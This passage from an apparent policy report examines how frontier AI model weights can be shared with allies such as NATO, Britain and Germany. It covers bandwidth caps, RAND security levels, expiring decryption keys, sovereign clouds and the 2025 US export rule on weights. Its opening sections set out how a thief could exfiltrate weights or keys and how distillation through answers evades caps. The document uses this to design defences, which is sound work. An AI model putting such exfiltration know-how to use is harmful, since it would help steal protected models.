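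A thief could beat this estimate by first compressing the weights to four bits each, which loses some quality, and finish in 46 days. If ten links each have the same cap, thieves using all of them could finish in nine days. The cap therefore has to apply to the total across all links, and someone the supplier trusts has to control the equipment that enforces it.

A bandwidth cap does not stop someone from walking out with a drive, and it does not protect small secrets. If a spy has already copied the encrypted weights during delivery, the spy needs only the decryption key, which is typically 256 bits long and would pass through the capped link in less than a thousandth of a second. The encrypted file and its key therefore both need protection, even though neither is useful alone.

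A cap on outgoing data also does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains an imitation on the model's answers. If a token takes up about 32 bits as plain text, a link of 1 megabit a second can carry 2.7 billion tokens of answers a day. That is an enormous amount of training material, and it looks just like normal use. A lower cap would slow distillation, but also the ally's own work. NATO's reported peak of 300 billion tokens a month would need an average of 3.7 megabits a second if all of them were answers. Much of that total is presumably input, which the cap does not affect, but a busy alliance could still find 1 megabit a second too little. Limits on each user and checks for suspicious patterns of questions would be more useful against distillation, though on an isolated copy the recipient would have to run them.

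### RAND's five security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, published the most widely used scale for this kind of security in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024). The report identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into a building. It defines five security levels (SLs), each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

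| Level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
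| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels describe how well a system resists theft, so a system could stop meeting its level even if nobody changes it. An attack that needed a state agency in 2024 may need fewer people now that AI models can do much of the work.

To defend against the most capable attackers, RAND recommended completely isolated networks, physical limits on outgoing data, and hardware that allows inference without releasing the weights. It compared this hardware to the tamper-resistant boxes that banks use to protect cryptographic keys. RAND thought nobody could yet reach SL5, its security level for stopping such attackers, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security agencies.

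Later assessments of developers' security were discouraging. *AI 2027*, a forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, put its fictional leading American company at SL2 and working towards SL3, based on the forecasters' judgement rather than an audit. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its most capable models, aimed mainly at criminal groups and other non-government attackers. The protections were not intended to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, so Anthropic was not claiming to be at SL4.

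Gladstone AI, an American consultancy, reached a similar conclusion about data centres in April 2025, arguing that Chinese spies could get into any AI data centre in the United States. Gladstone removed some technical details before publishing, so outsiders cannot check all of its reasoning. Developers and hosts may also have improved their security a good deal since these assessments, particularly after the incidents of 2026.

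The department grants Impact Level 6 approval to systems that can handle secret government information. The approval mainly concerns whether the customer's data will leak, and it does not correspond to a RAND level. A network can protect that data well and still allow the customer to copy the developer's weights. But the guards, clearances and isolation that protect the data also protect the weights from outsiders, so the copy of o3 at Los Alamos may have been safer from Chinese spies than OpenAI's own copy.

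This matters when judging how much risk a copy for an ally adds, because a thief will usually choose the easiest place to steal from. Suppose, for illustration, that the developer's own systems have a 10 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year and a well-guarded isolated copy has a 1 per cent chance. If the risks are independent, one copy raises the total only slightly, to 10.9 per cent, but ten such copies raise it to nearly 19 per cent. Improving the developer's own security would do more good than refusing the first ally's request.

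The illustration leaves out official copying by the recipient, which depends more on trust than on cyber defence. It also treats every copy as equally well guarded. A supplier that offered the same model to a large intelligence agency and a small ministry would have to plan for the ministry's level of security.

### What the developer gives up

The developer cannot monitor an isolated copy for misuse unless its own staff and filters operate within the deployment, as in OpenAI's arrangement. It also learns less about how its model fails, because the most demanding users cannot send it their logs.

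Repairs also take longer on an isolated copy. When Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to the public service within weeks. An isolated copy would keep the old safeguards until the recipient had received, tested and accepted the new classifier. The recipient might reasonably delay, because a new classifier can also block harmless requests, as Anthropic's did.

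An isolated copy also ties up expensive computers. Vox reports that moving Venado to the secure network cut off scientific projects already using it, and that this was one big reason for two new supercomputers at Los Alamos. Generous and his co-authors found that in late 2025 the United States had little ability to use the most powerful models for many defence needs, mainly because it lacked suitable computers and a quick way to buy things. An ally with a smaller budget would run into the same problems sooner.

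Recall is the hardest control to replace when a copy is isolated. The developer cannot delete a copy it cannot reach, so the main technical option is a decryption key that expires. The protected software keeps the key only in memory and stops running the model on a set date unless the developer approves a renewal. Anthropic has said under oath that it cannot shut down Claude Gov, which implies that the model has no such mechanism.

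Expiring keys must work even if the recipient tries to defeat them. The recipient controls the clocks on a closed network, so the protected hardware needs its own clock or must expire the keys after a set number of answers instead of days. Expiry has no effect if the recipient has already extracted the weights, so recall works only as long as the earlier protections do.

An ally would also have reason to dislike an expiring key. The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk partly because it suspected a hidden way to interfere with Claude, and the key would give a foreign company or its government an actual off switch. An ally could reasonably refuse to use a model with such a key in air defence and still accept it for reviewing software or translating documents.

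A 30-day key would give an ally far too little time to replace the model if the developer refused to renew the key. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refusal* estimates that the Pentagon would need at least three months to remove Claude, because staff would have to rearrange the data going into their systems and check that the replacement worked as the military expected. A six-month key would be safer for the ally, but a recipient that had broken its promises could keep using the model for up to half a year.

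## Isolated systems for NATO, Britain and Germany

Between September and November 2025, American technology companies announced three "sovereign" cloud systems for allies. Google would supply NATO and the British Ministry of Defence with clouds that have no connection to the internet. OpenAI would offer its models to German public bodies through a cloud owned by SAP, a German software company. The suppliers promised that the allies would keep control but did not name the AI models they would provide, so the announcements do not show that any of the three allies runs a frontier model on a closed network.

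### Google's cloud for NATO

Google Cloud (2025) announced its NATO contract on 24 November. The buyer is the NATO Communications and Information Agency, which also manages the alliance's access to OpenAI's cyber models. Google gave the value only as "multi-million-dollar". The system is for classified work at the Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, which studies lessons from Russia's war against Ukraine, according to Breaking Defense.

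Google did not give the classification level. Google Cloud has announced that the same product has American authorisation for secret and top-secret work, but NATO has to approve its own system. Google did not say where the servers would be or who would run them from day to day. It promised only that the data would stay within "NATO's sovereign territory". NATO has no territory of its own, so this presumably means the territory of its members, which include the United States.

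Breaking Defense notes that the air-gapped product includes Gemini, Google's family of AI models. But Google did not say whether NATO had bought Gemini or which version it would get, so outsiders cannot tell how far the system lags behind the public models. The American government's copies have lagged by anywhere from about 14 months for GPT-4 to one month for o3. Google planned to install NATO's system "in the coming months", and it is unclear whether the centre was using it by late 2026.

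A separate NATO purchase shows more clearly what the alliance wants from an isolated model. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Secure Cloud Service* (2026) is a tender for a prototype for about 100 users that can handle information up to NATO Secret. The supplier must either provide a commercial model that runs entirely on the prototype's own hardware or give NATO the tools to train one. NATO must be able to adapt the model to its missions, and the system must log every question and answer.

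The tender also requires filters to stop malicious inputs and leaks of classified data, and controls to stop anyone from extracting the model. These measures mainly protect NATO's secrets and the supplier's weights, and do little to stop NATO staff from asking for help with something dangerous. NATO expected to sign contracts around 4 September 2026 and have the AI service working three months later, though the funding still needed approval.

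### Google's cloud for the British Ministry of Defence

The British deal is the only one of the three with a published price, £400 million, which Google Cloud (2025) announced on 12 September. The servers will keep the ministry's data on British territory, and Google will hire a specialist team in Britain to manage the technology.

The UK government described the purpose of its system more precisely than NATO did. Its *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened* says defence intelligence and national security specialists will use the system and share classified information with the United States. AFP's *UK announces £400 mn Google Cloud info contract* (2025) quotes the government's aim to "deploy the same technology" as the Americans.

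Neither side published the classification level or the length of the contract. Google promised to integrate its "advanced AI and machine learning tools" but did not name a model, so the size of any lag is unknown here too. It is unclear how much of the system was in service by late 2026.

Sharing information with Washington gives Britain some protection against a cut-off, because American agencies would lose part of their own link to British intelligence. But it also means a cut-off would hurt Britain even if the servers kept running, since a system for exchanging secrets is much less useful when Washington stops sending them.

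### OpenAI for Germany

NATO and Britain each signed a contract for their own system, whereas OpenAI for Germany is a commercial offer to many public bodies. OpenAI and SAP announced it on 24 September 2025 and planned to launch it in 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). They expected millions of public employees, including researchers, to use it for tasks such as managing records and analysing administrative data. They did not publish a price, a classification level or the name of a government customer.

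The service will run on Delos Cloud, which belongs to SAP and uses Microsoft's Azure technology. According to Delos Cloud (2024), Delos owns the infrastructure, operates the platform and licenses the products. SAP planned to expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI models. This suggests that OpenAI's models will run on German computers, but the companies did not say so outright or name the models.

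Delos is physically separate from Microsoft's own cloud. According to european.cloud's *Delos Cloud*, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, monitors and controls the technical data that leaves Delos. A system with outgoing traffic has no air gap, so OpenAI for Germany, which runs on Delos, is closer to a dedicated instance run by a local host than to the copies on American classified networks.

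BTW Media's *Delos Cloud GmbH sells hosted capacity that still depends on racks* reports that Delos opened operations centres near Gütersloh in September 2025 and near Leipzig in January 2026, while its data centres were in final preparation for production. In October 2026 BCC, an IT company, announced that it would help organisations move to Delos, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *BCC ist Delos-Cloud-Partner für sichere Migration und Governance* (2026). So Delos was still looking for customers, but the announcement does not establish whether they could use OpenAI's models yet.

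The federal government held a separate competition for its shared AI platform. Deutsche Telekom's *Telekom to Build Sovereign AI Platform for the German Federal Government* (2026) announced in May that Telekom and SAP had won the contract, after Google withdrew a complaint about the procurement. A second contract went to the German firm SVA. onvista's *Bund vergibt Auftrag für KI-Cloud an Telekom-Tochter T-Systems* (2026) reports that the ministry is spending €250 million in total and wants open standards and open-source software to reduce its dependence on any one company. Telekom said it would use its existing data centres, including one in Munich with 10,000 Nvidia processors, so even this German alternative seems likely to depend on American chips.

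### Who controls each system

The announcements only partly answer the five questions about control of a shared model. The table fills some gaps with what each design implies.

| Question | NATO | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Any model would sit on the isolated servers; their host is not public | Any model would sit on servers in Britain | Probably Delos, if the models run on its chips |
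| Who sees the prompts? | NATO, and perhaps an outside operator | The ministry, and perhaps Google's British team | The public body, and perhaps Delos; OpenAI's access is not public |
| Who applies the safeguards? | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Who can update the model? | Google supplies a new version; NATO presumably accepts it | Google supplies a new version; its British team probably installs it | OpenAI supplies a new version; Delos probably installs it |
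| Who can switch it off? | Whoever runs the servers | The ministry, and perhaps Google's British team | Delos; OpenAI's powers are not public |

The gap in the third row matters most to the developers. The public documents do not show whether anyone at Google would find out if a British analyst asked Gemini for help with an attack.

### What "sovereign" means

NATO members have little consensus on what counts as a sovereign cloud, according to RUSI's *Ukraine-NATO training and analysis team gets classified, AI-enabled Google Cloud* (2025). The disagreement delays purchases and makes it harder for national systems to work together. In these three deals, "sovereign" covers local storage, local staff and the ability to run without the supplier.

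All three systems offer some form of local storage, which is the easiest promise to keep. It puts the data under local law and makes it harder for a foreign government to seize the machines. But the company that runs the machines may still be able to read the data or switch the machines off.

Local staff don't always work for a local company. Delos, a German company, gets its operations staff from Arvato Systems, a German IT firm, whereas the British system's team will work for Google. If the US government ordered Google to stop, that team would have to choose between their employer's instructions and the ministry's needs.

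Hiring local people helps a government to vet them, but they could also be the first to lose access under an American order. The order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under a similar order against Google, the company would need a licence to send a new model to British engineers on its own team.

To keep data secret, one of the two designs in NATO's 2026 tender has a commercial cloud process NATO's data inside protected memory while NATO keeps the master keys on its own hardware. That hardware releases a temporary key for each session only after remote attestation. The customer therefore checks the supplier's machine before trusting it with data, which is the reverse of the check a developer might use to protect its weights.

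With this design, if an American court ordered the cloud company to hand over NATO's files, it would get only encrypted data. But the company could still switch off the machines. NATO would control the master keys, but they would be kept on American soil, at a NATO headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia.

The hardest claim to judge is that a system can run without its supplier. Google's product works without a connection to Google, but it may still need Google's updates, replacement parts and staff. european.cloud makes a stronger claim about Delos, that it would keep working in a crisis without software updates, but does not say for how long.

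### After an order to stop support

If Washington ordered Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to stop supplying and supporting these systems, the isolated machines would probably still work the next day, because the weights and chips would be on the ally's network.

An expiring licence could quickly disable an isolated system. Some business software checks a licence file and stops working after a set date. If a supplier renews the file every year and is ordered to stop nine months after the last renewal, the system has three months left, even if its hardware still works. An expiring decryption key would have the same effect. None of the suppliers mentioned licence periods or expiring keys when they announced the deals, and a buyer would have to settle both in the contract.

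Delos could keep its own operators, but the Ministry of Defence would need staff with the passwords and training to take over from Google's team. Without them, a fault that Google's engineers normally fix in an hour could stop the system for days.

Over the following weeks and months, newly discovered security flaws would remain unpatched, and an attacker could still reach them through data that staff carry in. NATO's tender requires a secure way to bring patches into the system. A security authority might therefore restrict what users can do on an unpatched system, or withdraw its approval, even if the machines still work.

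Worn-out hardware would probably matter later. If a tenth of Delos's planned 4,000 GPUs failed each year and SAP could not replace any, 2,916 would still work after three years, nearly three-quarters of the original number and enough for a slower service. The ten per cent rate is illustrative, and losing a few essential network switches could do more damage than losing hundreds of GPUs. A stock of spare parts would help with both GPU and switch failures.

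The model itself would become outdated fastest in cyber work. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks the best models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace continues, a model frozen on the day of the order would, after six months, face attackers whose models could complete tasks 2.4 times as long, and after a year almost six times as long. The newest models have improved faster than this trend, so the real gap could be wider.

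A model that stops receiving updates does not get worse at translating Polish documents or summarising a report. It would lack recent knowledge, but staff could give it new documents to read. If the licence and staff were secure, an ally could probably rely on it for routine work for a year or two, and perhaps longer with spare parts. Relying on it to find software flaws before an attacker does already looks risky after six months without updates. These estimates are rough because none of the three suppliers has published a test of its system without support.

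### Microsoft's promise and the critics

Germany has the most developed plan for a cut-off. Delos Cloud (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft to keep services running if sanctions restrict Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Delos could then use the necessary Microsoft code to serve affected customers, according to Techzine's *SAP strengthens European digital resilience with cloud alliances*. Bloomberg Law's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) linked the deal to American sanctions against the International Criminal Court. The same Delos announcement included an alliance with Bleu, a French provider that also uses Microsoft's technology.

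The code would help only if Delos had engineers who understood it well enough to repair it. Arvato Systems' *National Cloud Providers Announce Increased Cooperation* (2025) welcomed the plan but noted that its organisation and technical details were still unclear. It also warned that moving customers to Delos would be complex and slow, and would not cover all of Microsoft's services. This criticism is credible because Arvato helps to run Delos and has little reason to disparage it.

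The published descriptions of the agreement cover Microsoft's services and do not mention OpenAI's models. Delos might therefore keep its cloud running after an American order but have no right to keep using OpenAI's models. An authority that buys OpenAI for Germany should ask for a separate promise covering the model weights.

Critics doubt that a German owner can make Microsoft's software sovereign. A statement in the Bundestag lobby register, apparently from the Open Source Business Alliance, says that outsiders cannot independently check the software or its interfaces. Data could leave through a maintenance connection without the authorities noticing. Monitoring by the BSI makes this less likely, but it can miss data deliberately hidden in permitted traffic.

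Harald Wehnes, a computer scientist in Würzburg, argues that data is not safe in any American company's data centre. In slides published by the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2026), Germany's computer science society, he cites three cases in which he says Microsoft cut customers off: Amsterdam Trade Bank, officials of the International Criminal Court and Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner.

The cases support part of his argument. Amsterdam Trade Bank belonged to a Russian bank under sanctions, and the sanctions against Nayara came from the European Union, so neither is a clear example of the United States acting against an ally. The court's case is more worrying because the court is in an allied country, though Microsoft has denied that it stopped serving the court as a whole. All three customers used connected services, which a supplier can suspend remotely. An isolated system would have removed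 that danger, but it would still have needed updates.

Microsoft has promised to go to court to fight orders to suspend European cloud services. A legal challenge could help against a long suspension, but Anthropic had only about 90 minutes to comply with the June order, and the government lifted it before any urgent court ruling.

Delos's German ownership gives it an advantage, since a US order to Microsoft would not directly require SAP's staff to switch anything off. But the US government could threaten SAP's large American business, and American export rules can still apply to American software after it reaches Germany. The agreement with Microsoft therefore protects Delos better against an order aimed at Microsoft than against one aimed at SAP.

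Allies could test much of this before a crisis. For example, the Ministry of Defence could run the system with its own staff for 90 days, keeping Google's staff out and refusing all updates. It could also set the clocks forward on a spare copy to find out which licences expire. But allies could not test how Google would respond to a real order.

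## The 2025 American rule on sending model weights abroad

An American company that puts a frontier model on an ally's own computers has to send the weights abroad, which the US government can forbid. In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first American rule on sending weights abroad, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The rule let companies from the United States and 18 allies hold the weights of the strongest closed models, and kept them from almost everyone else. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026, but it remains the most detailed official attempt to sort countries by how much the US government trusts them with AI.

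BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites American intelligence assessments that advanced models could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS also expected them to bring large economic and social benefits when trusted organisations ran them securely, so it needed a way to decide which organisations to trust.

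### Which models needed a licence

Exporters check BIS's list of controlled goods and technologies, each of which has a code, to find out whether they need a licence. The rule added the code 4E091 for the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. An operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers.

To get a sense of that threshold, suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and manages 40 per cent of that during training. A developer with 30,000 such chips would need about three months:

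10^26 operations ÷ (0.4 × 10^15 per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 30,000 chips = 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

Later fine-tuning counted towards the total. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, BIS believed that no existing model had reached the threshold but expected the most advanced models to reach it soon.

Developers could still publish weights openly without a licence. BIS judged that the benefits of open publication "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the whole control largely symbolic because it did not cover open models such as Llama and DeepSeek. That criticism is reasonable when the aim is to keep AI from adversaries, who can download those models. Allies can download them too, so the rule mattered to them only for closed models.

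BIS also exempted closed models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model. If matching that model took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models trained with less than that needed no licence, even if they exceeded the original threshold. A Chinese laboratory could therefore loosen the American control by publishing a better open model. This was sensible, since there is little point in denying an ally a model no better than one it can download. A closed model built on an open one also needed no licence if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher.

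The control also covered some models that no American had worked on. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) explains that BIS claimed authority over weights that foreigners trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export controls, which most developers of such models use. If France's Mistral had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, it would have needed an American licence to give the weights to a Polish ministry.

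### The same model in Japan, Poland and the United Arab Emirates

BIS (2025) required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. It made an exception for recipients based in the United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan or the United Kingdom. If a recipient had a parent company, the parent also had to be based in one of these countries.

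These recipients could hold the weights almost anywhere if the building met certain security conditions. The exception did not apply in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, such as China. Everyone else had to apply for a licence, which BIS would normally refuse under a "presumption of denial".

Whether an American developer may send a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations to data centres in Japan, Poland and the United Arab Emirates depends on who would hold the weights there.

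| Who would hold the weights | Japan | Poland | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American or Japanese company, in a secure data centre | No licence needed | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| A local company or government agency | No licence needed if the data centre is secure | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |
| A subsidiary of a Chinese company | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused | Licence needed, normally refused |

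Microsoft could thus have kept the model in its own data centre in Warsaw or Dubai, but the Polish army would have needed a licence to keep it on its own servers, and BIS expected to refuse one. For weights, BIS treated Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine, the same as the Emirates. NATO's training centre in Bydgoszcz might have qualified for the exception, because NATO has its headquarters in Belgium. The exception covered "entities", which presumably included government bodies as well as companies.

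BIS also controlled onward transfers, so a Japanese company that received the weights could not freely pass them on to a Polish partner. However, companies based in the listed countries did not need a licence to let permanent employees of any nationality work with the weights. The June 2026 order was much stricter, since it initially covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

### Conditions for holding weights abroad

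A data centre that held controlled weights under the exception had to meet standards consistent with FedRAMP High, the American government's strictest security standard for clouds that handle its unclassified data. BIS required an outside assessor accredited by the FedRAMP programme to confirm this every year, so a Japanese ministry with an isolated copy would have had to give such an assessor access to the data centre.

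Some of the conditions were very specific. The server rooms could have no windows, and the operator needed either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response time of 15 minutes. The operator also had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used, record how people used the model, and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips. The last condition could be difficult to meet if the host government tried to seize them.

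BIS also required operators to limit how fast data could leave through each connection to the weights. If someone could extract the full weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict that connection to a narrow interface, such as an inference-only one. A link of 1 megabit per second could transfer a trillion one-byte weights in about 93 days, so it would have needed such an interface. The operator could have avoided this requirement only by capping the link at about half a megabit per second.

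The operator had to deny unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a Chinese company. It also needed a programme to detect insider threats.

These conditions would have done little to stop a recipient from copying the weights for itself. BIS dealt with that risk mainly through its choice of countries.

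### Limits on computing power

An ally also needs chips to run a model, and it could train its own if it had enough of them. The same rule therefore limited where companies could install advanced AI chips.

A large cloud company from a listed country could apply to become a trusted operator, which would let it build data centres in most of the world without a licence for each shipment. A trusted operator could place no more than 25 per cent of its AI computing power in unlisted countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. A trusted American company with a million identical AI chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have put no more than 70,000 in Poland, which was unlisted.

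Other buyers in Poland would have shared a national allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of computing power, or about 50,000 H100 chips. Poland could have doubled the allocation by assuring Washington about how it would protect the technology. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that trusted operators' chips would not have counted towards the national allocation. A company from an unlisted country could also have become a trusted operator in a single country if its host government had an arrangement with the United States. The company's own allocation would have risen to about 320,000 H100s by 2027.

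These limits could have held back a company that wanted to build one of the largest training clusters in Poland, but they allowed plenty of chips for government work. SAP, for example, planned only 4,000 chips for the German cloud that is to run OpenAI's models. A Polish ministry would have found it much harder to get a closed model's weights than to get enough chips to run it.

### Why an ally could still use the model

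BIS allowed companies to offer API access. It told trusted operators that they could let customers use AI models over an API or rent computers for inference. It would restrict these services only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. Without the domestic restrictions, a Polish customer refused by a data centre in Warsaw could have bought the same service from one in Virginia.

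The rule treated the export of model weights differently from remote use of a model, in line with the bureau's longstanding view that remote use is not an export. API access is also easier to revoke than a copy of the weights.

A Polish cyber agency could therefore have used the same closed model as its Japanese counterpart, perhaps from a nearby data centre. It might also have had the model adapted to its work, since BIS allowed trusted operators to fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25 per cent of the computing used for the original training. But if a Polish customer wanted a new model above the threshold, those operators needed permission to train it.

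The rule also restricted some remote uses of chips. Trusted operators had to make sure that nobody used their chips to support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or for human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance.

The rule would have let an American company run an isolated copy of a model on Polish soil for secret work that Poland could not send over an API. The company would have kept formal control of the weights, but it would still have had to obey an American order to stop.

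### Objections and replies

The country list divided America's allies in ways that were hard to defend. It left out 17 of the EU's 27 members and 19 of NATO's 32, including Poland and the three Baltic states, which are among the NATO members most exposed to Russia. On the day the rule was announced, the European Commission objected that the limits on chips would apply to only some member states, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

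The division also split the EU's single market, in which companies are supposed to do business on equal terms. A company based in Munich could have held controlled weights in Salzburg without a licence, but an Austrian competitor there would have needed one. A startup that needed the weights of a closed model would have had a reason to move its headquarters to Germany.

American companies objected more to the controls on chips than to those on weights. In FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*, Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, said the rule threatened to fragment supply chains and discourage the use of American technology. He also accused the administration of rushing a complex rule without properly consulting industry. Ned Finkle of Nvidia said the rule would do "nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would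 control technology already found in gaming computers. Finkle could still be right about the effect on American sales, though Nvidia had an obvious interest in selling chips without limits.

The rule required heavy paperwork for chips. Trusted operators had to account for their chips twice a year, keep records for five years and show that their supply chains did not depend on certain Chinese equipment. A developer sending weights under the exception did not need the certificate that BIS required for chips, so its main burden was meeting the security conditions.

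Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, replied that the rule took account of allies' desire to share in AI's benefits and would keep the most advanced technology away from adversaries. BIS argued in January 2025 that the world could not realise those benefits without the active participation of allies and partners. It gave exporters until May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 to meet the main security conditions. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) adds that the rule came out of a broad interagency process, despite its last-minute publication.

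Raimondo's reply works fairly well for API access, which the rule left open. It does not explain why an Italian company could hold the weights and a Polish defence ministry could not. Both would have had to meet the same security conditions, so BIS could have assessed the site in Warsaw directly. The best reason for having a country list is that an inspector cannot check whether a government will keep its promises. But BIS then needed to give Poland a way to earn a place on the list. A country could double its chip allocation by giving assurances, but these did not change how the rule treated it on weights.

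### Withdrawal without a replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the new requirements would have stifled American innovation. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration also said the requirements would have damaged relations with other countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one.

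BIS said only that it would not enforce the rule. The rule stayed in the regulations, which left exporters unsure what to do. At a June 2025 meeting of one of the bureau's advisory committees, an adviser to mostly smaller companies said she would tell them to follow the rules as published, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025). She pointed out that senior officials were also promising more enforcement and higher penalties for export violations.

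The rule had still not been rescinded a year later. At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the May 2025 announcement. GAO accepted the department's explanation that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was covered by the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. BIS had not sent Congress that decision.

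When Lutnick cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the regulations still contained an unenforced 2025 rule that listed Britain as a trusted destination for weights and did not restrict API access. He used other legal powers and made no exception for Britain or any other country on that list.

BIS finally rescinded the rule through a new one that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms that this removed the country tiers and the programme for trusted data centres. The rescission also removed the control on weights.

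The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies from China or another restricted country. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American. BIS (2026) presented the measure as a way to stop companies from getting round existing chip controls, and its announcement does not mention model weights.

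By December 2026 no general rule on weights had replaced the old one. Poland has gained on paper, since its ministries no longer face a standing presumption that BIS will refuse them a closed model. Japan has lost a written exception that its agencies could have used to plan an isolated copy. The Commerce Department could still stop a developer from delivering an isolated copy to either country by sending it a letter. The administration has preferred to negotiate with countries one at a time.

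## Access in exchange for alignment in the Gulf and Pax Silica

Under the 2025 rule, companies and agencies from the United Arab Emirates, like those from Poland, would normally have been refused the weights of the strongest models. Two days after the Commerce Department announced that it was dropping the rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi for the unveiling of a 5-gigawatt AI campus, which his officials called the largest outside the United States. In return for chips and data centres, the Emirates had promised to invest in America and to keep the technology from others, especially China. The Trump administration has since set up two wider schemes on similar terms, an export programme and a coalition called Pax Silica.

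### The terms of the Abu Dhabi campus

G42, an Emirati AI company chaired by the country's national security adviser, is building the campus. The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. According to the White House, the Emirates agreed to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones to keep chips from being diverted to other countries. Two months earlier, the Emirates had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The pledge is more than twice the country's annual economic output, so it is sensible to treat it as an ambition.

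American officials had worried for years about G42's links with Huawei and other Chinese companies. To meet an American demand, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and said it would remove Chinese equipment. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

Removing Chinese hardware did not end the use of Chinese models. In September 2025, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

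Washington has released the chips in batches. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that batch would need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 per cent of the planned campus's power capacity. Approving a small share at a time lets American officials see how G42 behaves before they approve more.

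The rule that took effect in November 2026 kept this control. Holland & Knight explain that advanced chips for the Emirates need a licence unless Washington has already approved every company in the deal. The two governments also set up a working group on AI. It first met in April 2026, according to the Emirati newspaper The National, whose report of the meeting mentions no specific commitments.

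The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi is much larger than the 2025 rule would have allowed. The rule would have let American operators place at most 7 per cent of their capacity in a single unlisted country, so they would have needed about 71 gigawatts worldwide to fill the campus (5 ÷ 0.07).

### Who would hold the weights

OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt part of the campus, a week after Trump's visit. G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. The announcement did not name the models that would run there or mention weights. But a model's weights have to be loaded onto the computers that run it, so if OpenAI serves customers from Abu Dhabi, a copy will be in the UAE, on machines that American companies operate.

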